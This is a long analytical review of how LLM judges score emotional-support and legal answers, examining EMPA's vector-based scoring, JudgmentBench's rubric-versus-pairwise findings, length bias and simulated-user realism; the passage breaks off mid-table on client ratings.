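A model passes a scenario if it meets two requirements. The first is the energy gate, a minimum amount of total effective work. The second can be met in either of two ways: the final state lies close enough to zero, or the model's actions have pointed in the right direction on average. As a formula, using the version in *Echo-N1*,

success = (E > ε₁) and (|P| < ε₂ or average cos θ > τ),

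where E is the total effective work, P is the final state, and ε₁, ε₂ and τ are thresholds set in advance.

The second route is a sensible concession because some troubles are too deep to resolve in one conversation, and a model that supports a grieving person in the right way shouldn't fail because the grief remains. Without the gate, though, a model could pass by giving a few well-aimed but trivial replies.

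For the first route, the gate adds little protection against crediting a passive model. The state changes only when the judge rates the model's behaviour, so the formula has no way to represent a person who calms down unaided. The geometry makes this precise. For any step,

|P + v| ≥ |P| − v · v*,

which means that no step can shorten the distance to zero by more than the work it does. Over a whole conversation, Lin's distance can't fall from 29.5 to 2 unless the model has done at least 27.5 of effective work. The gate therefore changes the result on this route only if its threshold is higher still.

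### The final score

A pass or fail is too coarse to rank models, so Zhang and colleagues also compute a score from nine measures in three groups:

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.4 | Reduction in distance from zero; total effective work; sum of all net ratings |
| Efficiency | 0.2 | Effective work per turn; average effective work of an action; directness of the path |
| Stability | 0.4 | Share of turns that helped; average alignment; penalties for harmful or showy replies |

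They convert each measure to a scale, average the three in each group and then apply the weights:

score = 0.4 × outcome + 0.2 × efficiency + 0.4 × stability.

Dividing total work by the initial deficit keeps easy scenarios from looking better than hard ones. A model that did 29.5 units of work with Lin would score 100 on that measure. Several measures have no upper limit, so a very good model can score above 100.

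*Echo-N1* gives efficiency only half the weight of the other two groups because Zhang and colleagues worry that rewarding speed would produce impatient, preachy models that rush to a solution. They also argue in principle against any fixed set of weights. They suggest that a crisis service should care most about stability, while long-term companionship can tolerate detours and practical counselling should value speed. The published ranking nevertheless uses one set of weights for everything.

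### What the record revealed about the models

The newest systems on EMPA's leaderboard were models of early 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them. Zhang and colleagues write of 14 models, although the table has 16 rows. The group scores below are averages of the measures they publish:

| Rank | Model | Outcome | Efficiency | Stability | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude 4.6 Opus | 113.0 | 121.4 | 94.3 | 107.2 |
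| 2 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 104.1 | 103.5 | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| 3 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 102.2 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 97.6 |
| 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 102.3 | 69.7 | 89.7 | 90.7 |
| 6 | Seed 2.0 | 104.1 | 59.8 | 85.1 | 87.6 |
| 12 | GPT-4o | 31.5 | 23.2 | 41.3 | 33.7 |

Seed 2.0, a model from ByteDance, matched Gemini 3 Pro on outcome, at about 104, but came sixth. Efficiency accounts for 8.7 of the 12.2 points between them, and stability for the rest. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as repeated soothing without progress, in which the model keeps validating the person's feelings because validation is safe. The paths of Seed 2.0 and similar models go back and forth in the middle of the affective axis, which supports this interpretation. Seed 2.0 also rarely failed a scenario outright but often ran out of turns.

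This explanation is incomplete, however. Zhang and colleagues also write that Seed 2.0 and Kimi K2 push people towards action before they feel understood. A model may well be too timid with one person and too hasty with another, and a developer couldn't tell which happened from a low efficiency score, but could from the quotations for each turn. Zhang and colleagues also link the soothing to safety training, but the leaderboard offers little support for that, because the top three models had safety training too.

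Seed 2.0 tied with Gemini 3 Pro on outcome only because it scored higher on the sum of all net ratings (134.2 against 113.9). Gemini 3 Pro did better at reducing the person's distance from zero (98.1 against 90.9) and on total effective work (100.3 against 87.2). The sum ignores direction, so a model gains points for progress the person didn't particularly need, which the effective work measure should prevent. Echo-N1, the model that the team trained for emotional support, scored 145.6 on the sum, higher than any model on the later leaderboard, but only 69.8 on reducing distance.

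Among the scenario types, simulated people who needed motivation and had severe distress were the hardest for every model. High thresholds also consistently lowered scores, though less when the person's main need was cognitive. Zhang and colleagues infer that a guarded person may accept help with thinking before accepting comfort. This hypothesis is useful, but it is based on simulated people and would need testing on real ones.

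Results in individual scenarios can differ from the averages. *Echo-N1* reports one hard scenario about work in which Gemini 2.5 Pro used all 45 turns without success, while Qwen 3 235B succeeded in 16. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better overall, but with only 30 scenarios, the gap of about a point between them is weak evidence that it is the better model.

Later work suggests that tests of single replies may miss this kind of behaviour. *MICA* (2026), a study of training models for emotional support, varied how much the training signal depended on how the rest of a conversation turned out. This changed how models handled long conversations but barely affected their scores on EmoBench and EQ-Bench, which test single replies.

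### A hidden state built from the judge's opinions

The most serious objection to EMPA is that, after the starting estimate, its state P is just a running total of the judge's own ratings. The update formula doesn't depend on what the user does next. In the published procedure, the judge rates a stretch as soon as the model's latest reply arrives, before the user has answered it. If the judge gives the affirmation +3 and Lin then writes, "You sound like my careers adviser", her recorded state has already improved. The judge can take her irritation into account when it rates the next stretch, but the formula never corrects the earlier step.

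Errors can therefore build up. Suppose the judge overrates every motivational remark by one point. After twelve ratings, Lin's state is 12 points better on that axis than it should be, almost half her starting deficit. The mistake also changes the weights, so the formula begins to treat motivation as solved and rewards replies that address something else. The director uses the same estimate to tell the simulated user how to behave, so she may start acting on the judge's mistake. Agreement between her behaviour and her estimated state would then be weak evidence that the estimate is right.

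One remedy would be to have a judge make a second estimate of the state from the user's messages alone. If the two estimates differed, a developer would know to look more closely. EMPA's perturbation tests show that its score responds when someone changes a reply or a persona, but they don't show that the estimated state is accurate. Zhang and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which people rated replies as if they were the persona, but the raters disagreed too much for their ratings to serve as a standard.

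The persona card defines Lin's needs, and the judge can read it, so her state is hidden only from the tested model. This makes judging easier than it would be with a real user, who has no card. The judge would then have to infer the person's needs as well as the effect of each reply, and a wrong guess about the needs would set the wrong ideal direction for the whole conversation.

A related difficulty is that the geometry treats the three axes as perpendicular, so a change on one should not predict a change on the others. Yet Zhang and colleagues describe the underlying kinds of empathy as related, though distinct. For example, a person who feels accepted often thinks more clearly. If the judge is also prone to the halo effect, one good impression can earn points on all three axes.

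The judge's identity matters too. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang and colleagues name Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and also rank it first among the models tested. Five of that report's scores reappear in EMPA's leaderboard, including Gemini 2.5 Pro's own 90.7. The judge may have favoured itself, but the effect can't have been overwhelming, since three newer models, two from other companies, scored well above it. The team tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on a related task, choosing the more empathetic of two replies. It chose correctly with the replies shown in either order 88.8% of the time on one set and 92.0% on another. But it needed a prompt of several thousand tokens, written with psychologists, and its performance collapsed when the team shortened it.

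### Numbers chosen by hand

EMPA's fixed rules always give the same scores for the same ratings, but people chose the numbers in those rules. These numbers include the indicator weights of 1, 1.5 and 2, the penalties of 4 and 5, the three success thresholds and the 40/20/40 split. Zhang and colleagues give reasons for several of these choices, but a reason for penalising an insult more than a factual mistake doesn't show that the ratio should be 5 to 4.

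Weighting outcome, efficiency and stability equally would leave the top three models in place, but Qwen 3 235B would overtake Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Seed 2.0 would drop from sixth to seventh. The broad division between strong and weak models would remain, though the order in the middle depends partly on a subjective choice of weights.

EMPA is also inconsistent about the range of its ratings. Its appendix assumes that each net rating lies between −2 and 2, which would make the largest possible action √12, or about 3.46. The efficiency measures use this figure as a theoretical maximum. But the scoring key runs from −5 to +3, so a reply that earned +3 on every axis would have a size of √27, or about 5.20. This explains how Claude 4.6 Opus could score 139 on effective work per turn, where the maximum is supposed to be 100. Using 5.20 instead would cut two of the three efficiency measures by a third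 and lower Claude's final score from 107.2 to about 101, but it would not change the order of the models.

Those two measures are also nearly the same. One is total effective work divided by the number of turns, and the other is the average effective work per action. They differ by less than 9% for every leaderboard model that scored above zero, so the efficiency score counts nearly the same quantity twice.

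The third efficiency measure, directness, compares the length of the path with the straight-line distance between its ends, regardless of where the path leads. Qwen 3 8B, which came last, scored 85.0 for directness, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 81.4, because it made people worse along a nearly straight path. Directness accounted for 5.7 of Qwen's 12.2 points.

The measure of reduced distance is also easy to misread. On the appendix's scale, 0 means that the person's distance from balance doubled, 50 means that it didn't change, and 100 means that it disappeared. Seven models scored below 50, including GPT-4o at 18.7, so on average they left people further from balance than before. Zhang and colleagues name Llama 3.1 8B as the only model with a negative effect, which doesn't fit their scale.

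EMPA publishes its formulas and the separate measures, so a reader can find these faults and calculate how much each one matters. Correcting the ceiling from 3.46 to 5.20, for example, takes one line of arithmetic. The ratings are harder to check, because no calculation can establish whether Lin's affirmation deserved +3 or +1.

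## Which judge does better in side-by-side tests?

No calculation can show whether Lin's affirmation deserved +3 or +1, but a researcher can change a reply in a known way and see which judge detects the change. Zhang and colleagues did this with emotional support in EMPA, where a judge using a rubric caught showy empathy that a direct judge apparently rewarded. Yang and colleagues did it with legal work in JudgmentBench, where lawyers who scored answers against a rubric barely recovered the intended order of quality, while lawyers who compared answers in pairs recovered it almost perfectly. Both findings have weaknesses, and they conflict less than they seem to, because EMPA tested the rubric against a direct score and JudgmentBench tested it against pairwise comparison.

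### The same reply for different needs

Zhang and colleagues started with 251 replies that suited the person they addressed. Every reply had positive effective work, averaging 2.61. They then edited the persona card to make a high-priority need a low-priority one, and the judge rated the same reply again in the same conversation. A judge that takes the person into account should usually lower its score.

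EMPA's score fell in 72.5% of the pairs, and the average change was −1.22. The median change was only −0.17, so large drops in a minority of pairs account for most of the average.

The formula can produce a small drop without any help from the judge. EMPA's starting rubric allots up to 9 points to the priority of each need. Suppose the edit takes all 9 off Lin's motivational deficit, which changes her starting state from (−7, −14, −25) to (−7, −14, −16). If the judge gives the affirmation the same ratings as before, (0, +1, +3), its effective work is

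(14 × 1 + 25 × 3) / 29.5 ≈ 3.02 before the edit, and

(14 × 1 + 16 × 3) / 22.4 ≈ 2.77 after it.

The score drops by 0.25 although the judge hasn't changed a single rating. A plain total of the ratings would be 4 both times.

To find out how much the formula contributes, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary weighted sum of the ratings. They also list results for a direct judge, a language model that scores the reply without a rubric. The table covers this test and one with showy replies:

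| Test | Version | Mean change | Median change | Score fell | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed needs (251 pairs) | Full method | −1.22 | −0.17 | 72.5% | 3.2% |
| | Rubric without the formula | −0.09 | 0.00 | 46.2% | 44.2% |
| | Direct judge | −0.25 | 0.00 | 29.1% | 52.2% |
| Showy replies (98 pairs) | Full method | −4.36 | −4.68 | 81.6% | 3.1% |
| | Rubric without the formula | −0.36 | −0.42 | 85.9% | 5.1% |
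| | Direct judge | +1.65 | +1.33 | 25.5% | 4.1% |

On reversed needs, the rubric without the formula tied in 44.2% of pairs, while the full method tied in only 3.2%, so much of the full method's sensitivity to the reversal came from the formula. In many of the tied pairs, the judge probably gave the same ratings under both cards. This isn't a fault in EMPA, because the formula is meant to weight ratings by need, but it means the test partly just confirms that a weighted sum changes when its weights do.

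With so many ties, the comparison also depends on how a researcher counts them. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026), a method that uses the same criteria to score single answers and to choose between two, reports its accuracy at choosing in two ways, once with ties as errors and once for decided cases only. Yang and colleagues instead count a tie as half a success. Here is the share of successes on EMPA's reversed-needs test under each rule, where success means that the score fell:

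| Version | Ties as errors | Ties as half | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 72.5% | 74.1% | 74.9% |
| Rubric without the formula | 46.2% | 68.3% | 82.8% |
| Direct judge | 29.1% | 55.2% | 60.9% |

With the formula, the rubric raised the score in about 24% of pairs, compared with about 10% without it. These figures assume that no pair counts as both a tie and a drop. The formula breaks most of the ties, but some in the wrong direction. With ties left out, the rubric does better without the formula.

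Two features of the test could lower scores for reasons unrelated to the reversed needs. The edited cards also gave the person new dislikes, such as analytical conclusions and abstract jargon, so some replies may have lost points for their vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues also used only replies that had scored above zero. Some of those scores were probably high by chance, so a second rating would tend to be lower even under the same card. Rating some replies twice under the same card would have measured this effect.

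### Real replies and showy ones

In the other test, Zhang and colleagues replaced 98 replies with showy ones. The replacements were emotional platitudes, motivational slogans, or psychological jargon that over-interpreted the person. For Lin, the three kinds might read "My heart breaks for your beautiful, brave soul", "Believe in yourself and nothing can stop you" and "You are re-enacting an unresolved attachment wound".

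Both rubric versions lowered their scores in more than 80% of pairs. The version without the formula did so slightly more often, in a reported 85.9% of pairs, so the formula wasn't needed to detect showy replies. (That figure can't be exactly right for 98 pairs, since 84 would be 85.7% and 85 would be 86.7%.) The direct judge's score rose by 1.65 on average. Taken at face value, this is the clearest evidence in EMPA that a judge without written criteria gives higher scores for displays of feeling.

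The sizes of these changes are hard to compare, however, because the three versions use different scales. A drop of 4.36 on one scale and 0.36 on another doesn't mean the full method is twelve times as sensitive. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless compare the versions by average absolute change. It is safer to compare the share of scores that fell under each version.

EMPA's rubric also covers this case by requiring the judge to penalize showy empathy, including piled-up metaphors and literary flourishes, on all three axes, whatever the reply was meant to do. The lightest such penalty is −2 on each axis, which amounts to −3.1 units of effective work for Lin if no credit offsets it. If the original reply was worth +1.2, the score would drop by 4.3, about the average drop that Zhang and colleagues observed.

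The test therefore shows that a judge can follow a specific rule about showy empathy, whereas Ji and colleagues found that a general warning about style barely helped their judges of research ideas. But Zhang and colleagues had refined their rubric against real model outputs to catch this fault, so we can infer little from the result about kinds of showiness they didn't foresee. A fairer comparison would have given a direct judge the same warning in its prompt.

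A more basic problem is that the paper doesn't make clear what the "direct judge" was. The table describes it as a language model judging without a rubric, but in the text, Zhang and colleagues attribute the same figures, including the rise of 1.65 and the 52.2% of ties, to the size of the action vector, |v|. That would be a very different measure, because |v| comes from the rubric ratings.

It would also reverse the meaning of the result. The formula for |v| squares each rating, which removes its sign, so penalties increase the size just as credit does. Lin's affirmation has a size of 3.16. A showy reply with −2 on every axis has a size of √12, or about 3.46, and one with the harshest penalties, (−4, −5, −5), has a size of 8.12. If the figures describe |v|, the score could have risen because the judge penalized the showy replies, and EMPA contains no test of a direct judge.

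### Thirty legal tasks

JudgmentBench is much clearer about what its raters did. Yang and colleagues took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a collection built by the legal AI company Harvey. The tasks include revising an indemnification clause in the client's favour and outlining objections to a subpoena. Legal experts had already written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three levels of quality. Its prompt set six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance) all to "excellent", all to "good" or all to "intermediate". Yang and colleagues made the differences subtle on purpose. GPT-5.4 preferred the higher-level answer in only 67 to 69% of comparisons between neighbouring levels.

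The raters were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. On each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three against the rubric or compared them in pairs. The lawyers switched method from one task to the next and never used both on the same task. Together they produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgements:

| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric scoring |
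|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, all lawyers pooled | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate, the share of individual judgements that matched the intended order | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The time saved depends on the number of answers. Three answers make three pairs, so both groups made three judgements per task. With ten answers, judging all 45 pairs would take about 86 minutes at the median speed, while ten rubric scores would take about 47. If lawyers judge every pair, comparison stops being quicker than rubric scoring at around six answers. A ranking doesn't always need every pair, but skipping pairs leaves less evidence.

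### Why the two measures differ so much

A lawyer's choice in a single comparison matched the intended order only about two times in three. The correlation of 0.908 is higher because Yang and colleagues combined all the lawyers' choices on a task before ranking the three levels, so it doesn't measure how often a lawyer chose the better answer.

Combining many lawyers' choices can rank answers much more accurately than relying on one lawyer. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer is right 66.9% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. In the data, the combined choices put two levels in the intended order on 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on which levels were compared.

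The rank correlation also magnifies small differences, because there are only three levels to rank. Without ties, it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1 on any one task, so swapping two neighbouring levels in a perfect ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

Every lawyer who scored a task used the same rubric, so pooling their scores can't remove any error the rubric led them all to make. Pooled rubric scores put two levels in the intended order in 53% to 60% of tasks, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance with only 30 tasks.

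A benchmark with many raters per task can use the pooled ranking, but a partner choosing between two drafts has only one judgement, so the win rate is the better guide. Comparison's win rate is 13 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 19 points.

### How the rubrics missed the difference

The rubrics' total scores varied widely, so the problem wasn't simply that every answer got nearly full marks. Yang and colleagues found that when answers from two different levels were compared on individual criteria, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties, with both answers getting the same points. In comparisons of excellent and intermediate answers, the excellent one earned more points on a criterion in 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%.

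This could happen with a criterion such as "identifies the change-of-control clause", because a shallow memo and a deep one can both identify the clause and earn the point. Yang and colleagues checked 84 items from five of the rubrics and found that 67 related to the six qualities the prompt had varied, but mostly to completeness.

Removing the deductions for errors and irrelevant material barely changed the lawyers' ranking, but it changed GPT-5.4's much more under the same rubrics. On average, GPT-5.4 gave intermediate, good and excellent answers 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 positive points, which is the intended order. But it also deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points, leaving totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the excellent answers came last. Without the deductions, it ranked excellent answers above intermediate ones in 83% of tasks instead of 37%.

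GPT-5.4 may have been too harsh, or the longer answers may have contained more mistakes. A developer can read the recorded deductions to find out which.

The same pattern appeared in all eight language models that Yang and colleagues tested as judges, so the lawyers' result did not occur only because people find rubrics tedious. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the intended order in 89.0% of its comparisons but only 46.5% of the time with the rubric. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 82.0% and 53.3%.

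### The longer answer usually won

Claude Opus 4.8 recovered the intended order better than the lawyers did, but a judge with no legal knowledge could have beaten them all by picking the longer answer. The higher-quality answer was longer in 99.3% of the pairs that the lawyers compared, and excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones.

To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers and reversed which answer was longer. They kept each excellent answer and had the model write a new, longer version of the lower-quality one. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the original lower-quality answer had 1,000, the new version would have about 3,000. Over 300 pairs, the lawyers chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

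Yang and colleagues estimate the role of length with a simple model. They call the advantage associated with length L and the rest of the advantage Q:

- Before the reversal: 70.3 = 50 + Q + L
- After the reversal: 43.7 = 50 + Q − L

Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length is associated with about 66% of the original 20.3 points above chance. The remaining 7.0 points, with a confidence interval of 0.7 to 13.2, are some sign of a preference for excellent answers apart from length, but the size of that preference is very uncertain.

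The model assumes that being longer helps an excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that rewriting the rival changed only its length. Either assumption could be wrong. A longer memo can cover more exceptions and explain its reasoning more fully, so part of the 66% may reflect better quality. In the original comparisons, a larger gap in word count also didn't make the lawyers more likely to choose the longer answer.

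The model predicts that lawyers would have chosen the excellent answer 57.0% of the time if both answers had been equally long, which is close to the 54.2% that rubric scoring achieved. The two figures come from different sets of answers, and rubric scores may also benefit from length, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Yang and colleagues didn't repeat the reversal with rubrics, so the advantage of comparison over rubrics at equal length is unknown.

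In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) give another reason for caution. They gave answers features that appeal to model judges but don't improve quality. The judges' preferences flipped in about 35% of cases when they compared answers, but in only 9% when they scored them separately. A judge that notices very little could also have a low flip rate, but Tripathi and colleagues conclude that the separate scores reflected quality better.

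This is probably because a judge comparing two answers looks for any difference between them, and the easiest differences to see are often superficial. This is a particular concern for emotional support, where a showy reply can look warmer than the plain one beside it. EMPA doesn't include a pairwise judge, so the lawyers' success with legal memos doesn't show that comparison would work for emotional support.

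### Was the intended order the right one?

Yang and colleagues measured success by agreement with an order they had created themselves. Nagl, who discloses that he works on rubric judges, criticises this design in his review of legal grading. The prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real answers are usually better in some respects and worse in others. Nagl adds that real answers differ in the issues they address, which rubrics are good at detecting. He also notes that nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers.

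Yang and colleagues tested Nagl's objection about mixed qualities. They generated pairs of answers in which each answer was strong on some qualities and weak on others, but one was better on average. GPT-5.4, the only judge, matched the intended order in 58% of comparisons without rubrics and 45% with them, about as large a gap as before. This weakens the objection, but the differences still came from a prompt, and the experiment doesn't show how lawyers would have judged the answers.

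Lawyers with four to seven years of practice agreed with the intended order in about 74% of their comparisons, but those with 20 years or more agreed in only 56%. This is another reason to doubt that order, because if senior lawyers are better judges of legal work, the prompts may not have produced the quality they look for. The most senior group had only seven lawyers, so this is only weak evidence.

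Rubrics did better in a study that Nagl reports, in which Cope and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 205 student scripts from four US law exams. With the professor's rubric, its grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93, compared with 0.66 to 0.80 with an open prompt. Having GPT-5 compare scripts in pairs with the rubric brought no further improvement. Students miss different issues, and a professor's rubric lists the issues that matter. But the study judged GPT-5 against the grades of the same professor whose rubric it used, which gave rubric grading an advantage, just as Yang and colleagues' design may have favoured comparison.

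Some legal researchers doubt that there is one correct ranking of answers. In *LegalBench2*, Guha (2026) treats legal quality as a matter of degree on which experts can reasonably disagree. The benchmark ranks answers by several attorneys' pairwise preferences, and Guha proposes separate leaderboards for individual attorneys. On this view, a lawyer who disagrees with the majority may be applying a different standard rather than making an error. In JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues found that 66.2% of lawyers' choices matched the majority choice of the other lawyers who had compared the same two levels on the same task. The data can't show whether the remaining choices reflect different standards or errors.

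### What would reconcile the results

EMPA varied quality by introducing one fault, showy empathy, which its rubric names and penalizes. JudgmentBench varied the general depth and care of an answer, but its rubrics mostly checked whether certain points were present. In both studies, the rubrics' success depended heavily on how well their criteria matched the change in quality. A legal rubric with a criterion for second-order consequences might have separated JudgmentBench's three quality levels better, and EMPA's rubric might have missed a fault that it doesn't mention.

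The two studies also compared rubrics with different alternatives. EMPA compared its rubric with a judge that, if the table is right, gave each reply a direct score. JudgmentBench used pairwise comparison and had no direct scores, so it can't show whether the lawyers would have done better or worse by giving each memo a mark out of ten. Both studies could be right, because a rubric could improve on direct scores and still do worse than pairwise comparison.

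JudgmentBench also changed two things at once. The lawyers either scored answers separately with a rubric or compared them without one. To separate the effect of comparing from the effect of the rubric, a study would need a third group that compares answers using the rubric, and ideally a fourth that scores them without it.

Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026), in *CriterAlign*, tested three of these four combinations on computer code. Their judge, the language model Qwen2.5-VL-32B, had to predict whether people would prefer program A, prefer program B or call a tie. People may care about how a web page looks or how simple the code is as well as whether it runs, so this is a question of preference and not just of correctness. The judge's accuracy depended on the method:

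| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Score each program separately on written criteria | 47.5% to 55.0% |
| Compare the programs without written criteria | 60.4% |
| Compare the programs on each criterion | 61.8% |
| Full CriterAlign method | 66.3% |

Comparing the programs on each criterion was at least 6.8 points more accurate than scoring them separately, but only 1.4 points more accurate than comparing them without written criteria. In this experiment, comparing the programs therefore improved accuracy much more than adding a rubric did. A language model wrote the criteria for each task, so a rubric written by experts might have helped more.

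The full method gains another 4.5 points by addressing problems that also affect JudgmentBench and other pairwise tests. When two programs tie on a criterion, a model tries to split it into up to two finer ones. For example, "works well on a phone" might become "the menu fits the screen" and "the text is readable without zooming". The judge then repeats each comparison with the programs in the opposite order, and the method discards any criterion whose verdict changes. Finally, the judge receives guidance about considerations that people valued and it had overlooked or overrated. Li and colleagues derived this guidance from a separate fifth of the data.

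A similar change might have helped with the legal rubrics, where three quarters of the criterion-level comparisons were ties. For example, the criterion about identifying a change-of-control clause could be replaced with two criteria, one about explaining what triggers the clause and one about explaining its consequences for the client. Yang and colleagues suggest using rubrics to guide comparisons instead of to produce scores.

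However, CriterAlign loses one advantage of rubric-grounded judging, because a reader can't calculate its result from the verdicts on the criteria. In the last step, a language model reads all the verdicts and decides which program is better overall. Li and colleagues chose this over a fixed formula because a serious error in the code can outweigh several small advantages in style, and a weighted sum handles such cases poorly.

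Comparisons can also help write the rubric. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) has a model compare pairs of answers while another model is in training, and adds new criteria based on the differences it finds. In law, this might turn an unexplained preference for one memo into a criterion that other lawyers can examine. But if lawyers tend to prefer longer memos, the model might explain that preference with a criterion like "covers the issue in depth", which would hide the bias toward length.

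A harder problem for both combinations is that a preference doesn't show how good either answer is. Nagl points out that a script's rank depends on the other scripts in the pile, while an exam needs a grade that stays the same when the pile changes. EMPA also needs a score that doesn't depend on comparison, since its formula moves Lin's state by a definite amount after each stretch of conversation. Knowing which of two replies was better for her wouldn't show how far to move her state, or even whether either reply helped.

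One remedy would be to compare every answer with a few fixed examples of known quality. A reply to Lin that beats an example worth +1 and loses to one worth +3 would score between the two, and the judge could give a reason on each axis. Nagl notes that nobody has tested this kind of comparison on legal answers. For emotional support, someone would first have to establish that the examples were worth +1 and +3 to a person like Lin.

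## How can anyone check a judgement about a hidden state?

To establish that a reply was worth +3 to Lin, a researcher needs evidence about Lin from a source other than another judge, because judges who agree may all be making the same mistake.

Consistency limits how valid a measure can be but doesn't guarantee validity. In classical test theory, a standard mathematical account of psychological measurement, two measures with reliabilities r₁ and r₂ should not have a correlation above √(r₁ × r₂). Eberhardt, Vehlen and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of large language model rating scales*, had a small language model answer eight questions about patients' engagement from transcripts of 1,131 therapy sessions with 155 patients in Germany. The eight answers were consistent with one another, with a reliability of 0.95. The patients also rated their relationship with the therapist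 on a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.86. The maximum expected correlation between the two measures was therefore √(0.95 × 0.86) ≈ 0.90, but the actual correlation was 0.38.

Engagement and a good relationship are different things, so 0.90 was not a realistic target. Even the patients' own ratings of their motivation and of the relationship correlated at only 0.61. Still, the 0.95 figure does not show how loosely the model's ratings followed what patients reported.

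### Inventing the person

Researchers who simulate a user can set the hidden state before the conversation starts. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes a test in which the instructions for each simulated user specify a level of suicide risk. Clinicians read 90 of the conversations and rated the risk, so the researchers could count how often the rating matched the instructions. A mismatch is ambiguous, because the clinician may have missed the signs or the simulated user may never have shown them.

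*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE, a test in which a model plays a user and keeps that user's emotion score. Each user has a personality, a recent event to talk about, a goal and a hidden intention, such as wanting to vent without getting advice. The scenario includes prewritten rules for how the user reacts to different kinds of reply. After each reply from the tested model, the model playing the user works out how the emotion score should change and then decides what to say. The final emotion score is the tested model's grade.

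The emotion scores correlated at 0.818 with ratings on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire on whether a helper comes across as understanding, respectful and sincere. They correlated at 0.788 with ratings of the dialogue itself. No human client filled in the questionnaire. The language model DeepSeek-V3 read the simulated user's inner thoughts and rated them against 12 statements from the inventory. By default, DeepSeek-V3 also played the user. The 0.818 correlation therefore shows that the model's emotion scores agree with its own reading of the thoughts it wrote alongside them, but it doesn't validate the scores against human experience.

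Two other results are more informative. The rankings of ten tested models had correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 across four models playing the user, so the ranking doesn't depend much on which model plays that role. DeepSeek-V3's own scores also placed it only 12th of 18, which is some evidence against favouritism. In a human check, four annotators read 100 dialogue contexts and said whether the user's emotion should rise or fall. SAGE agreed with them 85.3% of the time on average, and they agreed with one another 78.5% of the time. The annotators judged a fictional character from the same description that SAGE had, so the result shows that the emotions SAGE assigns are plausible to an outsider.

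### How simulated users differ from people

The best evidence on how realistic simulated users are comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators talking to the same agent. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of resemblance to human behaviour and ratings, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

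People were terser and less polite than the simulators. About 29% of their turns were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49%. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also reports more politeness markers in simulated turns (39.2%) than in human ones (19.9%). Simulators volunteered more information at once and complained less about mistakes. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulators also rated the agent more highly than people did, with GPT-5.1's overall rating higher by 18% of the scale.

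There are newer models than these, but Zhou and colleagues found that generally more capable models weren't reliably more lifelike simulators. In a small trial, they prompted GPT-5-mini to act more like the people they had observed. Some of its habits became more human and others less, and its score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) points out that reading simulated conversations one at a time can miss patterns visible only across many dialogues. For example, a courteous customer who supplies every detail is believable in a single conversation, but it isn't realistic for all of a thousand customers to behave that way.

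Half of EMPA's simulated people reject generic comfort, so excessive cooperation may be less of a problem there. But real distressed people may resist in other ways, such as giving one-word answers or changing the subject. A model that handles scripted defensiveness may not handle those. Zhou and colleagues say that clinical settings need their own comparison with human users.

### Answering as someone else

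In EMPA's pilot, Zhang and colleagues had annotators take the simulated user's place. Annotators studied a persona card until they could respond as that person, then rated each turn in the first person, asking whether they would feel understood and supported. The pilot was meant to show whether EMPA's scores track what people feel.

The ratings varied too much to serve as ground truth, for several reasons. Some cards described lives that few annotators knew anything about, such as elite climbing or a rare disease, and others described extreme self-loathing. The annotators often relied on stereotypes. Their own values and mood also affected their ratings, which drifted over time. Zhang and colleagues add that the same reply can comfort one person and patronise another, so reliable labels would require raters who resemble each persona.

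These are good reasons to distrust the ratings, but most also apply to the judge. EMPA's judge is instructed to adopt the persona's perspective, which the annotators found so difficult. One model may give steadier answers than several people only because it uses the same stereotype every time.

### Asking the client

Real clients can say how a session felt. *CARE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) studied 793 text-based sessions between professional counsellors and 82 clients of a Chinese online service. After each session, the client answered 12 questions on a scale of 1 to 5 about agreement on goals, the usefulness of the tasks and the bond with the counsellor. Several language models then predicted those answers from the transcript. The team's own model, also called CARE, is a small Llama model trained on ratings from other clients in the same collection.

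| | Goals | Tasks | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlation with the client's rating** | | | |
| The client's own counsellor | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| CARE | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| **Average squared error** | | | |
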